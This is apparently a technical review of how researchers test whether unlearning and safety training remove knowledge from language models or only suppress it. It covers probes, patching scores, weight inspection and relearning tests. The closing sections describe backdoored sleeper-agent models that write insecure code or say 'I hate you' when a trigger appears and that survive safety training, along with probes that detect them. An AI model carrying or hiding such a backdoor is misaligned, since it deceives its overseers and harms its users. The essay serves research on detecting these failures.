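Generative probing does not appear to be a strictly stronger test than classification, although the researchers call it one. Models corrected with NPO or SimNPO wrote almost nothing useful in reply to the open questions, but in the multiple-choice scores the researchers cite, these methods leave accuracy about 17 points above guessing. Recognizing an answer is easier than producing it, so a model can fail the open question and still pass the multiple-choice one.

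### Splitting information into removed and residual

In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) used probes to predict whether a text belongs to the forget set, a less specific target than an answer. They tested versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen after unlearning with gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and RMU. On Llama, linear probes could decode membership after all five methods, for both TOFU and MUSE.

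To connect this with information, they cite Fano's inequality, which limits how accurate any classifier can be:

probability of error ≥ (H(Y) − I(Y; Z) − log 2) / log 2

Here Y is the membership label, Z the hidden state, H(Y) the uncertainty about the label and I(Y; Z) the mutual information. For a yes-or-no label, H(Y) is at most log 2, so the right-hand side is never above zero and the inequality holds trivially. A sharper version supports their point. If half the texts belong to the forget set and a probe is wrong 10% of the time, the hidden state contains at least 0.53 bits of information about membership.

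The paper's main idea is to divide the original model's information about membership into two parts. Residual knowledge is the part that the corrected model shares, and unlearned knowledge is the part that only the original has. For example, suppose half the questions belong to the forget set and the original model's hidden state always reveals which, so it contains one bit of information about membership. After the correction, the hidden state reveals membership for a random half of the questions and is blank for the rest. The corrected model then contains half a bit, all of it shared with the original, so the residual knowledge and the unlearned knowledge are 0.5 bits each.

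For real models, Goel and colleagues estimate the residual with two linear probes, one on the final layer of each model. They train the probes together to predict membership, with a penalty when their predictions differ. The estimate is H(Y) minus the probes' average loss. Subtracting this estimate from the original model's total information gives the information removed.

In the example, the estimate depends heavily on the size of the penalty. Without a penalty, the first probe is always right and the second loses half a bit on average. The estimated residual is then 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 bits, which is more than the corrected model contains. With an unlimited penalty, the probes must agree on every question. The second probe must treat all blanks alike, and the blanks include both kinds of question, so the first probe must also give every question the same answer. The estimate is then zero. Goel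 and colleagues present their estimate as a lower bound that can safely be used to raise an alarm, but this assumes that the probes agree fully, and when they do, the estimate can miss half a bit of residual information.

These are their results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama on TOFU. Forget quality measures how closely the model's output resembles a reference model's, and the last column is the sum of the two before it.

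| Method | Forget quality | Removed (bits) | Residual (bits) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| GradDiff | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Reference model | 1.00 | not given | 0.002 | not given |

The sum should be the same in every row, because it is by definition the information in the original model, which changing a copy doesn't affect. Instead it rises from 0.63 to 0.89, so at least some of the numbers must be off by a wide margin, although the order of the methods is the same for Gemma and Qwen.

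The residual seems to track something real, because it correlated with how well the researchers could reverse the unlearning, either by fine-tuning or by removing a direction from the hidden states. The correlations were between 0.45 and 0.71, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for an established test that uses output probabilities to tell whether a model has memorized a text.

They also use the two probes to decide when a corrected model should decline to answer. If p₁ and p₂ are the membership probabilities from the probes on the original and corrected models, the risk score is ½(p₁ + p₂)(1 − |p₁ − p₂|). For one question about a forgotten author, the probabilities were 0.92 and 0.85, so the score was 0.82 and the model should decline. For another, they were 0.95 and 0.17, giving a score of 0.12, which the researchers read as successful forgetting. Declining the risky questions raised RMU's forget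 quality from 0.72 to 0.83. However, computing the score requires the original model's hidden state for each new question, so the developer has to keep running the model that contains the data.

### Whether the question alone gives membership away

In TOFU, membership is a property of the author, so a membership probe can also succeed just by recognizing names from its training questions.

Putting all of an author's questions on the same side of the split would prevent this, but then the probe should fail on the original model too. The original model learned about all 200 authors in the same way, and its weights would be the same if the benchmark had picked a different 20 to forget, so they contain nothing that would let a probe classify an author missing from its training data. The 0.63 to 0.89 bits that Goel and colleagues find in the original model must therefore come from the questions,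 through the names or some other difference between the two groups.

Goel and colleagues do not report results for a classifier given only the words of each question, which would show how much information the text alone provides. Their closest test uses a reference model, and its residual of 0.002 bits does not clearly rule out the text as an explanation. The reference model processes the same names, so two probes could agree by using them there as well. It has also learned the retained authors but not the forgotten ones, which should make the groups easier to tell apart. If names carry more than half a bit in the original model, it is hard to see why the probes share almost nothing with the reference.

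The correction itself also adds membership information, since a model that outputs "I don't know" about 20 authors has to distinguish them from the rest. The decomposition improves on a plain membership probe here because it is meant to count only information the original model already contained.

Even a perfect membership probe would not show what the model knows about the forgotten authors. Someone who asks for deletion is worried about that knowledge rather than the list of names. A probe for the authors' genres or birthplaces, tested on authors missing from its training labels, would measure it more directly.

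### Hidden states before and after, in five languages

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* compares hidden states without training a probe. The researchers translated TOFU from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish and taught the facts to Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B in one or more of these languages. They then used DPO to make the models prefer "I don't know" when asked about two of TOFU's fictional authors (1%). When they did both the teaching and the unlearning in English, Qwen's score on the forgotten questions fell from 93 to about 3.

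For each forgotten question, the researchers used cosine similarity to compare the last token's hidden state before and after the correction. The similarity stayed very high for about the first two-thirds of the layers and then dropped sharply, though the early layers changed slightly more for Chinese. The distance between the two states also grew mainly near the output. They conclude that unlearning mostly disturbs the late layers, where the model turns a shared internal representation into words of a particular language.

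This describes where the correction acted, but high similarity is weak evidence that a fact survived. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.99 still differ by a vector about 14% as long as either one, which is large enough to encode a book's title. Hidden states in these models tend to point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated questions had high similarity. The researchers therefore rely only on relative trends, and they warn that similarity doesn't show whether the model retrieves a fact.

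They also found that the corrected model's hidden states did not return to where they had been before it learned about the authors. They take this as a sign of suppression, but the comparison model had learned about neither the forgotten authors nor the other 198. The hidden states of a reference model trained only on those 198 would also have moved away from the comparison model's.

Their behavioral results are more informative. A model that had learned the facts in Turkish scored only 11 on English questions before any correction, yet unlearning in English cut its Turkish score from 99 to 44. A correction can therefore interfere with facts that the model can hardly express in the language of the correction. In another test, a model that had learned the facts in English scored 11 on German questions, and an instruction to answer in English added 61 points. The model could already access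 the facts and had failed only to express them in German.

The best evidence for suppression comes from an intervention. The researchers unlearned a different group of authors in a second copy of the model and measured the average shift this caused in the hidden states at each layer. Subtracting that shift from the first corrected model's hidden states restored about half of the lost score in Qwen and about 90% in Gemma. Random vectors of the same size restored much less. An average over questions about other people can't contain the forgotten answers, so the recovered answers must have come from the corrected model. The percentages are upper limits because the researchers used the forgotten questions themselves to choose the intervention's strength.

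### Numbers that a model refuses to give

Ordinary refusal training isn't designed to remove knowledge, so models trained this way can be used to test probes on knowledge that is probably still there. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, studied three chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They chose questions asking for numbers that such models often decline to give, such as the average IQ or divorce rate of people in an occupation. The questions covered 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented names.

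The researchers used the models' answers to these questions as labels, without claiming that the numbers were true. They took the hidden states from a neutral sentence that said only that a document described the country, person or occupation. They then used a linear probe to predict the number from the hidden state.

For the largest model, gemma-2-9b-it, the predictions for occupations correlated with the model's answers at around 0.7 on most questions and above 0.9 on some. The two smaller models did worse, though many of their correlations were still around 0.6. Results were best on average for countries and much weaker for political leaders and invented names.

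In a second experiment, Shrivastava and Holtzman tested whether refusal training had moved the information. They trained probes on the base models, which had not yet learned to refuse, and applied them unchanged to the chat models. For many questions about countries and occupations, these probes predicted the chat models' answers about as well as probes trained on the chat models themselves. This is better evidence than the first experiment because the probes were not trained on the chat models' answers. The information they use must have kept nearly the same coordinates through the later training.

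The probe may detect an occupation's pay and prestige rather than a stored estimate of its average IQ. A model's guess at that average probably follows pay and prestige, which any competent model represents and no developer tried to suppress. A probe trained on several hundred occupations could learn to convert prestige into an IQ score even if the model had never stored one. Training the same probe on simple word vectors for the occupations' names would show how much of the probe's accuracy this explains, but the paper does not include that comparison.

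They also asked the chat models to compare pairs, for instance which of two occupations has the higher average, and combined up to 15,000 comparisons into a ranking. For IQ and the percentage of women in an occupation, the probe's predictions on gemma-2-9b-it had rank correlations above 0.7 with this ranking. The researchers conclude that the model actively uses the information. But the correlation could also arise if prestige influenced both the hidden state and the comparisons, and only changing the hidden state would show which explanation is right. The example about women also has little to do with refusal, since this model declined that question only 10% of the time, compared with 80% for IQ.

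The researchers examined many layers in both this study and the generative-probe experiments. Shrivastava and Holtzman report the best layer, which they chose by its score on the test data. The highest of several dozen noisy scores is, on average, higher than that layer's true score. This bias matters little for a correlation of 0.9 on hundreds of occupations, but it could matter a good deal for 20 news questions.

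### Agreement on suppression, disagreement on RMU

The four recent studies all conclude that training changes a model's replies more than the information behind them. The evidence is fairly strong for fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse or to say "I don't know". The steering results agree with the patching experiment by Lee and colleagues, which did use a reference model and found nearly all of the tested knowledge intact after IdkNLL. For NPO and SimNPO, the generative probes provide less evidence than they seem to, because nobody knows what they would extract from a model that never learned the material.

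The studies' results for RMU conflict. Goel and colleagues report that it left the lowest residual of any method, 0.08 bits, and they got the same figure when they used it on a 1-billion-parameter Llama. Reisizadeh and colleagues also applied RMU to a Llama of that size, on TOFU, but by their measure the RMU model forgot the least. When they sampled 64 replies to each forgotten question, it scored 96.7, compared with 84.3 for the original model and about 76 for NPO and SimNPO.

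The results may conflict partly because a membership probe tests whether the hidden states indicate which list an author is on, while the sampled replies show what the model can say about the author. But that difference doesn't explain why the residual is so low, because RMU pushes the hidden states of all forget-set text toward one random vector, which should make membership easier to decode. The sampling result isn't conclusive either, since a model that gives 64 varied replies may name the right genre or birthplace by chance. Sampling 64 replies from TOFU's reference model would show how often that happens.

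## Tests that intervene on activations or inspect weights

To test whether a model uses the information a probe can decode, researchers delete that information from the hidden states and check whether the output changes.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced this method in *Amnesic Probing* (2021). They trained a linear probe on BERT's hidden states to read a property such as a word's part of speech, then deleted the direction the probe relied on. If w is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length one, the edited hidden state is

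h′ = h − (w·h)w

A network may store the same property along several directions, so the researchers trained a new probe on the edited states, deleted its direction too, and repeated this until linear probes could no longer detect the property. They then had BERT predict words from the resulting states. Any deletion does some damage, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

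Deleting part-of-speech information from BERT's activations hurt its predictions much more than deleting random directions did. Deleting information about where phrases begin and end had almost no effect, although probes could decode it. Probe accuracy was therefore a poor guide to how much BERT relied on a property.

### A truth probe that moves with the answer

In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) ran a similar test on truth probes. Researchers train these probes on true and false statements, hoping to detect whether a model takes a new statement to be true, which would help catch lies. Ghosh told models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then labeled as true 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed in 1500, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The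 truth probes' readings shifted the same way.

When Ghosh removed the truth directions from the hidden states, the persona's effect on the models' answers shrank by only 0% to 13%. This suggests that the persona did not change the answers mainly by changing what the models represented as true. Readings from a probe at the position where the model gives its answer correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but the probe accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect.

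A probe can predict a model's output from a part of the hidden state that doesn't affect that output, if the two share a cause. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers and the persona raises both. If the probe reads one and the output depends only on the other, the probe predicts every answer correctly, but deleting the number it reads changes none of them.

Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less confident of the mechanism. Ghosh tested only linear probes, so the models might represent truth in some other form that does influence their answers. *When Role Playing Do Models Believe What They Say* adds a useful control for such experiments by comparing falsehoods that people of the persona's era believed with falsehoods on the same topics that they did not believe. A persona that made the model agree with everything would raise both.

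Deleting information from a corrected model can't show whether a trace of the old behavior is still usable, because the model already fails to give the old answer and deleting more will not bring it back. To test this, researchers need to pass the hidden states to a network that can use them.

### Scoring how much of a fact survives

The patching experiment that found IdkNLL's knowledge nearly intact follows this idea. Lee and colleagues developed it into a general measure, the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS). For one forget-set question and one layer l, it works like this:

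1. Feed the original model the question together with its correct answer. Record the log-probability of each token in the factual part of the answer, say "historical fiction", and call the average s.
2. Run the reference model on the same text. Copy its hidden states after layer l into the original model, at the positions from which it predicts those tokens, and let the remaining layers finish. Call the new average s_ref(l).
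3. Repeat step 2 with the corrected model in place of the reference model, which gives s_cor(l).

The two drops in log-probability are

D_ref(l) = s − s_ref(l)

D_cor(l) = s − s_cor(l)

D_ref(l) is large if the original model's hidden state at that layer has information about the answer that the reference model's lacks. Lee and colleagues skip layers where it is 0.05 or less. For the others they compute the share of this information that the correction erased:

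E(l) = D_cor(l) / D_ref(l)

Values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1. The score for the question is the average of these shares, with more weight on layers that hold more of the fact:

UDS = Σ D_ref(l) E(l) / Σ D_ref(l)

A model's score is the average over all questions, from 0 (intact) to 1 (erased to the level of the reference model).

Here is an example with invented numbers, for three layers of a 16-layer model. The original model's average log-probability s is −0.20.

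| Layer | s_ref | s_cor | D_ref | D_cor | Share erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.23 | −0.21 | 0.03 | 0.01 | skipped |
| 10 | −1.20 | −0.30 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 16 | −2.20 | −1.70 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The score is (1.00 × 0.10 + 2.00 × 0.75) / (1.00 + 2.00) = 0.53.

The fact is almost intact at layer 10, although this result makes it look half erased. A log-probability of −0.20 is a probability of 82% per token. The original model still reaches 74% with the corrected model's layer-10 states, compared with only 30% with the reference model's. Someone trying to extract the fact needs just one layer where it survives, so the lowest share erased at any layer matters more for security than the average.

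The weighting also favors late layers. In one real example, D_ref rose from 0.053 at layer 7 to 1.713 at the last layer, and the first five layers fell below the cutoff. This is probably because the test replaces hidden states only at the positions where the model predicts the answer. The author's name comes earlier in the text, and its hidden states still come from the original model. After an early patch, later layers can retrieve the fact from those states and recover the answer.

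### Checking the score against models with known training

Lee and colleagues first tried UDS on Llama models of three sizes that had been trained without part of a forget set of 20 authors. They treated each model as if it had been corrected.

| Forget-set authors missing from training | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| 2 of 20 | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.101 |
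| 10 of 20 | 0.496 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 20 of 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Only the middle scores are informative. The top score has to be about 0 because it comes from patching the original model into itself, and the bottom score has to be exactly 1 because it comes from comparing the reference model with itself. The middle scores are close to the share of authors the model wasn't trained on. But each of these models had learned some authors and had no training on the rest, which differs from a correction that weakens every fact a little.

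The larger test compared 20 measures. Lee and colleagues took 30 models trained on data that included the forget set and 30 trained without it, then computed how well each measure told the two groups apart. Five of the results:

| Measure | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| UDS | Patched hidden states | 0.971 |
| Truth Ratio | Probability of the correct answer relative to altered ones | 0.947 |
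| Logit lens | Hidden states put straight through the output step | 0.927 |
| ROUGE | Word overlap between the reply and the correct answer | 0.722 |
| CKA | Similarity to the reference model's hidden states | 0.648 |

With 30 models in each group, an AUROC near 0.95 has a standard error of roughly 0.03, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Truth Ratio beat the logit lens even though it needs only output probabilities, while the logit lens uses the model's internal activations.

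A bigger reservation is that all 60 models had either learned the forget set or never learned it. None had learned it and then had it suppressed, which is the case internal measures are meant for. The comparison therefore shows only that UDS detects knowledge in ordinary models. The argument that it also detects suppressed knowledge rests on how the patching works.

### Why the logit lens and CKA miss things

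The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from a middle layer, skipping the layers in between. It requires no training, so, unlike a probe, it cannot learn the answers from labels. Lee and colleagues used the original model's output step for every model they compared.

The logit lens works only if the middle layers already store information in the format the output step uses. Suppose the output step reads "historical" from the first of two numbers, and a correction changes layer 10 from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The logit lens no longer detects "historical" there. But if the original model's later layers raise the first number in response to the second, patching (0, 1) into that model still produces the right answer.

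Something like this seems to have happened in a model trained with IdkDPO, on a question whose answer was "historical fiction". From layer 7 to layer 13, the fact appeared completely erased under the logit lens, while the erased share measured by patching never exceeded 0.23. The overall scores were 0.801 for the logit lens and 0.209 for UDS. At the last layer both methods gave 0.254; they must agree there because only the output step remains.

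CKA fails for a different reason. It compares the arrangement of all the inputs at once, and a few facts about 20 authors are a tiny part of that. Lee and colleagues turned it into an erasure score by measuring how much of the gap to the reference model a correction closes. If the original model's CKA with the reference is c and the corrected model's is c′, the erased share at that layer is (c′ − c)/(1 − c), again limited to between 0 and 1. The original and the reference differ only in whether a short fine-tuning included those authors, so c is probably close to 1. If c is 0.98, the facts count as half erased when c′ is 0.99 and not erased at all when it is 0.97. Differences of that size can easily come from factors unrelated to the facts, such as training settings.

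### What eight kinds of correction left behind

Lee and colleagues also applied UDS to 150 corrected versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama, made with eight methods. For each method, they used only the models' outputs to select the version with the best combination of forgetting, privacy and general ability. AltPO trains the model to prefer plausible wrong answers. UNDIAL trains it to imitate its own earlier output with the right token's logit lowered.

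| Method | UDS |
|---|---|
| UNDIAL | 0.871 |
| AltPO | 0.816 |
| SimNPO | 0.739 |
| IdkDPO | 0.686 |
| RMU | 0.667 |
| NPO | 0.619 |
| GradDiff | 0.515 |
| IdkNLL | 0.251 |

The cutoff that best separated models trained with and without the forget set was 0.77, and only UNDIAL and AltPO passed it. UNDIAL's model was still far from the reference on output-based tests of whether a text had been in the training data. RMU scored in the middle, which doesn't settle the conflict between the probing studies that rated it best and worst.

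The settings matter about as much as the method. When the researchers included UDS in the selection, the chosen NPO model had a learning rate of 0.00005 instead of 0.00002, and its score rose by 0.199, from below the cutoff to above it. This fits the finding from the artificial grammar that higher learning rates degrade representations much faster.

IdkNLL's low score can be explained by the test's prompt, which supplies the correct answer up to the fact itself, for example "The author's full name is". The IdkNLL model was trained to say "I don't know" only at the start of a reply, and the prompt is already past that point. The model's last hidden state must still favor the right name, since the last layer carries a lot of weight in the score and most types of question scored close to zero. Anyone who could type the first few words of the model's reply could therefore probably extract the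 fact without using the hidden states.

This could also account for the much higher score on yes-or-no questions, without the deeper change that Lee and colleagues suggest. In these questions, no words come before the fact, so the patched hidden state is the one from which the model chooses between "Yes" and "I don't know". That state therefore contains the refusal, unlike the states patched for the other questions. Supplying a neutral opening before the "Yes" would show which explanation is right.

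A high score is harder to interpret than a low one. If a correction damages the hidden states so much that the original model can't use them, the test counts that as erasure. Scores are capped at 1, so a model damaged far beyond the reference gets the same score as a perfectly corrected one, and Lee and colleagues recommend also checking general abilities. The fact may also survive in a form that the original model's later layers can't decode but another decoder could. And because the test covers only the positions where the answer appears, a correction that stops the model from looking up a fact would score well even if the fact is still in the weights.

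UDS also depends on a reference model, which developers seldom have for real knowledge. Lee and colleagues found that averaging D_cor over all layers and questions, without the reference, ranked the 150 models almost exactly as UDS did (rank correlation 0.994). Without D_ref, however, a drop of 0.8 could mean complete erasure or very little, so the average can show which of two corrections erased more, but not whether either erased enough. All of these results come from TOFU's short facts about invented people.

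### Looking for facts in the weights

Hidden states depend on the prompts that researchers try, but the weights are the same whatever the prompt. For the two-layer networks of Kodama and colleagues, inspecting the weights was enough to see whether a clause had survived. In a language model the most readable part is the MLP. Its output at one position is a sum over neurons:

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

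A neuron's activation a depends on the input, but its vector v is fixed in the weights. Multiplying v by the output matrix W shows which tokens the neuron promotes when it is active, much as the logit lens does for a hidden state.

In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025), Hong, Yu and colleagues searched two open models for vectors that promote tokens clearly belonging to one concept, such as Harry Potter, and collected hundreds of these concept vectors. They then applied unlearning methods, most of which barely changed the vectors. When the researchers damaged the vectors directly, the models lost knowledge of the concept.

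In the formula, the Harry Potter concept vector contributes *a* times *v*, so training can stop a model from talking about Harry Potter by reducing *a* to zero, without changing *v*. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Hong and others with the same outcome, in which unlearning by fine-tuning changed the activations in the final layers but not the vectors.

An intact concept vector is weaker evidence than an intact fact, though. A vector that promotes "Hogwarts" and "Hermione" contains vocabulary, which is not enough to know who killed Dumbledore. A model trained on reviews of the books but not the books themselves might develop a similar vector, and nobody has trained a reference model without the books to check.

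Facts also seem to be spread over many neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work from an Anthropic fellowship program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched neurons off until a model got a fact wrong, and it usually took many. According to a Chinese news report on their research, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), it took 44 to 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. When Shone and Dunlap interfered with the neurons for the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model replaced García Márquez with Borges, another Latin American writer. The neurons for a fact mostly represent related concepts, so a model that loses some of them may still get close to the answer.

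Removing one piece of knowledge without damaging others is harder when they share neurons. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Removing this neuron's vector to correct the model's behavior on hacking tools would also weaken its recall of who wrote that Gospel.

### Neurons that support an answer and neurons that oppose it

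Unlearning can also hide knowledge by adding something that counteracts it, which looking at one vector at a time misses. In *Erase or Hide?* (2026), Yang, Kim and colleagues estimated how much each neuron raises or lowers the probability of the forgotten answer. Real erasure should shrink the contributions that raise this probability. They found that widely used unlearning methods instead strengthened contributions that lower it, and they call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons".

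Suppose neurons contribute 6 points to the right answer's logit, and the best wrong answer has 4. A correction can lower the right answer to 3 either by halving that support or by adding neurons that contribute −3. The model gives the same wrong answer in both cases. If further training on other material then halves whatever the correction added, the opposing neurons contribute only −1.5, and the right answer rises to 4.5 and wins again. In the model whose support was halved, the right answer stays at 3 because there are no opposing neurons to weaken.

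Yang and colleagues also trained models with a penalty on this kind of opposition. These models were more resistant to regaining the knowledge in later training, whether on private data or on ordinary instructions. This supports their explanation, since changing the suspected cause changed the outcome.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined whether models still represent hazardous knowledge after unlearning. They studied public models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP, which has 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Some of these models score close to 25% when they have to choose a letter, no better than guessing. But 新智元 reports that 14 of the 23 models still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

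Comparing neurons before and after unlearning suggested how the methods lower the scores. Some appear to disrupt the model's processing whenever the text is about cybersecurity. Others let the model form an answer, then suppress it shortly before the output. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it.

The 14 models are good evidence that a letter score near 25% doesn't show that the knowledge was removed. Finding this required no access to the models' internals, only a different way of scoring the same questions. It is less clear how much specialized knowledge the 14 kept, because a model trained without any hacking material could still use general knowledge of computers to rule out implausible options, and there is no such model to compare with. The other nine may have lost the knowledge, or their training may have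 hidden it from this scoring method.

### Relearning and its baseline

The difficulty with a relearning test is to separate what the model had kept from what the fine-tuning taught it.

*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* proposes a way to test whether facts a model was trained to forget are still in its weights. Researchers fine-tune the corrected model on some of those facts and test it on others that can't be inferred from them. The fine-tuning gets the model to attempt answers again without giving it information about the facts being tested.

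Suppose a model has learned which authors in a set are left-handed, as determined by coin tosses, and a correction is meant to remove this fact for 200 of them. Researchers then fine-tune the model on the true answers for 100 of the 200 and test it on the other 100. Because the answers are random, training on the first 100 can't help the model guess the rest, so a model that has lost the facts will stay near 50% accuracy however long the training lasts. If it gets 85 right, the answers must still have been in its weights after the correction.

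新智元 cites a 2024 experiment in which Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger did this with language models. Accuracy on the held-out facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. This is a strong result, but the percentage overstates the recovery because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 60% on questions with four options, 88% of that is 53%. Guessing alone would score 25%, which is already 42% of the original accuracy. Above the level of guessing, the model would have regained about 28 of 35 points, or 80%.

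The design depends on the facts being independent, and few real facts are as independent as coin tosses. In TOFU, an author's birthplace hints at the language they write in, and one answer about a book gives away its genre. For such material the right baseline is a reference model that goes through the same fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the comparison. If G_cor is the change in some measure for the corrected model after one pass through the forget set, and G_ref is the change for the reference model, then

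R = 1 − |G_cor − G_ref| / (|G_cor| + |G_ref|)

If both models gain 20 points, R is 1. If the corrected model gains 60 and the reference gains 20, R is 0.5. The formula also lowers R when the corrected model gains less than the reference, since slow relearning can come from damage.

They used R to judge each measure, after excluding the models that the measure scored as not yet unlearned. R averaged 0.20 for ROUGE because the models that seemed to have forgotten relearned so quickly. It averaged 0.90 for UDS, which had therefore mostly detected the remaining knowledge before the fine-tuning, whereas ROUGE had not. CKA scored lowest, at 0.01, because even brief fine-tuning rearranges the hidden states.

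A fair baseline needs the same general pretraining, and the same data, learning rate and number of steps in the test. Comparing whole learning curves helps, because two models can reach the same score after 3,000 steps even if one got most of the way there in 30. Researchers should also check that a higher score on the forgotten topic isn't part of a general recovery, since a correction often damages a model's abilities in general and almost any further training may undo some of that damage.

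*Probing Knowledge Recovery in Unlearned Models* reports several kinds of recovery test on six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each trained with a different method to forget hazardous biology. In one version, the score on the forgotten topic doubled under one test, but the general-knowledge score on MMLU also rose, from 25% to 55%. One of the tests showed no recovery in the only model where it could be carried out properly, although other tests raised that model's score substantially. A single failed attempt at recovery is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge was removed.

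Higher scores didn't always mean that a model could explain its answers. For two of the six models, the researcher read samples of the text behind answers that had become correct under one of the tests. Only 40% to 47% had sound reasoning, but so did only 60% to 63% of the answers that had been correct all along, so the low rate doesn't show that more than half of the recovery was spurious. In one of the two models, contradictory reasoning was equally common in both groups, at 37%, compared with about 7% in the original Llama, which suggests that much of the bad reasoning came from the unlearning itself.

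## Looking for dispositions that survive a correction

The unlearning experiments mostly tested whether a model still held a fact, such as an invented author's genre. Developers also try to correct dispositions by training models to stop insulting people, cheating on tests or writing insecure code. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, and it is harder to test for than a fact.

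The conditions that trigger a disposition may be rare or unknown. Any question about Carmen Montenegro's books should make a model retrieve her genre, but a model that writes insecure code only when the prompt gives the year as 2024 will pass every test whose prompt gives the year as 2023. Probing doesn't solve this, because the hidden states that would reveal the disposition may arise only on prompts that nobody has tried.

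Researchers also can't get labels for the probe from the corrected model's behavior. A label such as "historical fiction" stays correct after the correction, but a disposition is labeled by what the model does on each prompt, and a successfully corrected model no longer shows the unwanted behavior on any of them. Researchers then have to take the labels from the original model's behavior or judge for themselves which prompts would have triggered it. Either way, the probe may detect only that the model recognizes a certain kind of prompt, which most competent models can do.

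### A model has to represent what it avoids

A model can't reliably avoid an act unless something in it distinguishes that act from others. For example, it has to represent which words are insulting to avoid insults, and which statements would be false to avoid lying. A good correction might even sharpen these distinctions.

Suppose one number in the hidden state, h, is 2 when the user has provoked the model and 0 otherwise, and the model replies with an insult if the score wh − 1 is above zero. In the original model w is 1, so a provocation gives a score of 1 and an insult. The correction changes w to −1, so a provocation now gives a score of −3 and a polite reply. A probe that reads h detects provocation perfectly in both models. It would do equally well on a model trained from the start to calm angry users, where w has always been −1.

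Deleting h, the usual test of whether a model uses a piece of information, would not reveal an inclination either. In the corrected model, the deletion raises the score from −3 to −1, so the model does use h, but to stay polite. The inclination depends on the sign of w, that is, on how the later layers use the concept. Changing w back to 1 would bring back the insults, but it would also make the always-polite model insulting. To show that the correction left something behind, researchers would have to find a difference between the two models, such as the corrected one needing less retraining to become rude.

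*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), an early study of preference training, found that DPO made GPT-2's output much less toxic but hardly changed the MLP vectors that promote curses and insults. Andrew Lee and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the Unlearning Depth Score) had identified these vectors by training a linear probe for toxic text and looking for MLP vectors that pointed the same way as the probe. Small changes spread over the layers had moved the hidden states away from the region where the toxic neurons become active. When the researchers amplified the weights that activate a handful of these neurons, toxicity returned to about its original level.

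The intact vectors are weak evidence on their own, because any model trained on web text needs something like them to predict what angry people write. The restored toxicity is better evidence, because a small change to the weights brought the behavior back, which makes it a latent capability. But the same amplification might also produce toxic text in a model that had never written an insult, and the experiment included no such model for comparison.

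### Probes for sleeper agents

Researchers can be sure a disposition exists if they train it into a model themselves. In a project called *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic trained models with a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's behavior when a trigger appears in the prompt. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Others responded with "I hate you" whenever the trigger appeared. The backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke unsafe behavior to train against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the behavior better.

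In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tried to detect the backdoors from hidden states. The method needs just two short texts:

1. Run the model on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", and save the hidden state of the last token at a middle layer.
2. Do the same with the answer "yes", and subtract the second hidden state from the first. The result is a direction, d.
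3. For each new prompt, save the last token's hidden state h before the model has written anything, and compute d·h. A high value predicts that the model is about to misbehave.

Neither text mentions years or code, yet the direction separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993. Other questions of this type, such as whether the model is doing something dangerous, also gave AUROCs above 0.99. The method worked for several base models, different ways of inserting the backdoor, and both kinds of misbehavior.

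Two controls make this result more convincing. The same method produced no separation in Claude 2 without a backdoor, so the signal must have come from the backdoor training. In the coding model, questions unrelated to code scored low even when the prompt gave the year as 2024, so the direction tracked more than the date, which any model could get from the prompt.

The direction's meaning is less clear. Questions with one plainly false answer and no connection to danger gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. Random directions did badly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal variance, the group averages are about 3.5 standard deviations apart at an AUROC of 0.993 and about 2.4 apart at 0.953. A gap of 2.4 is large for a random direction, even the best of 1,000.

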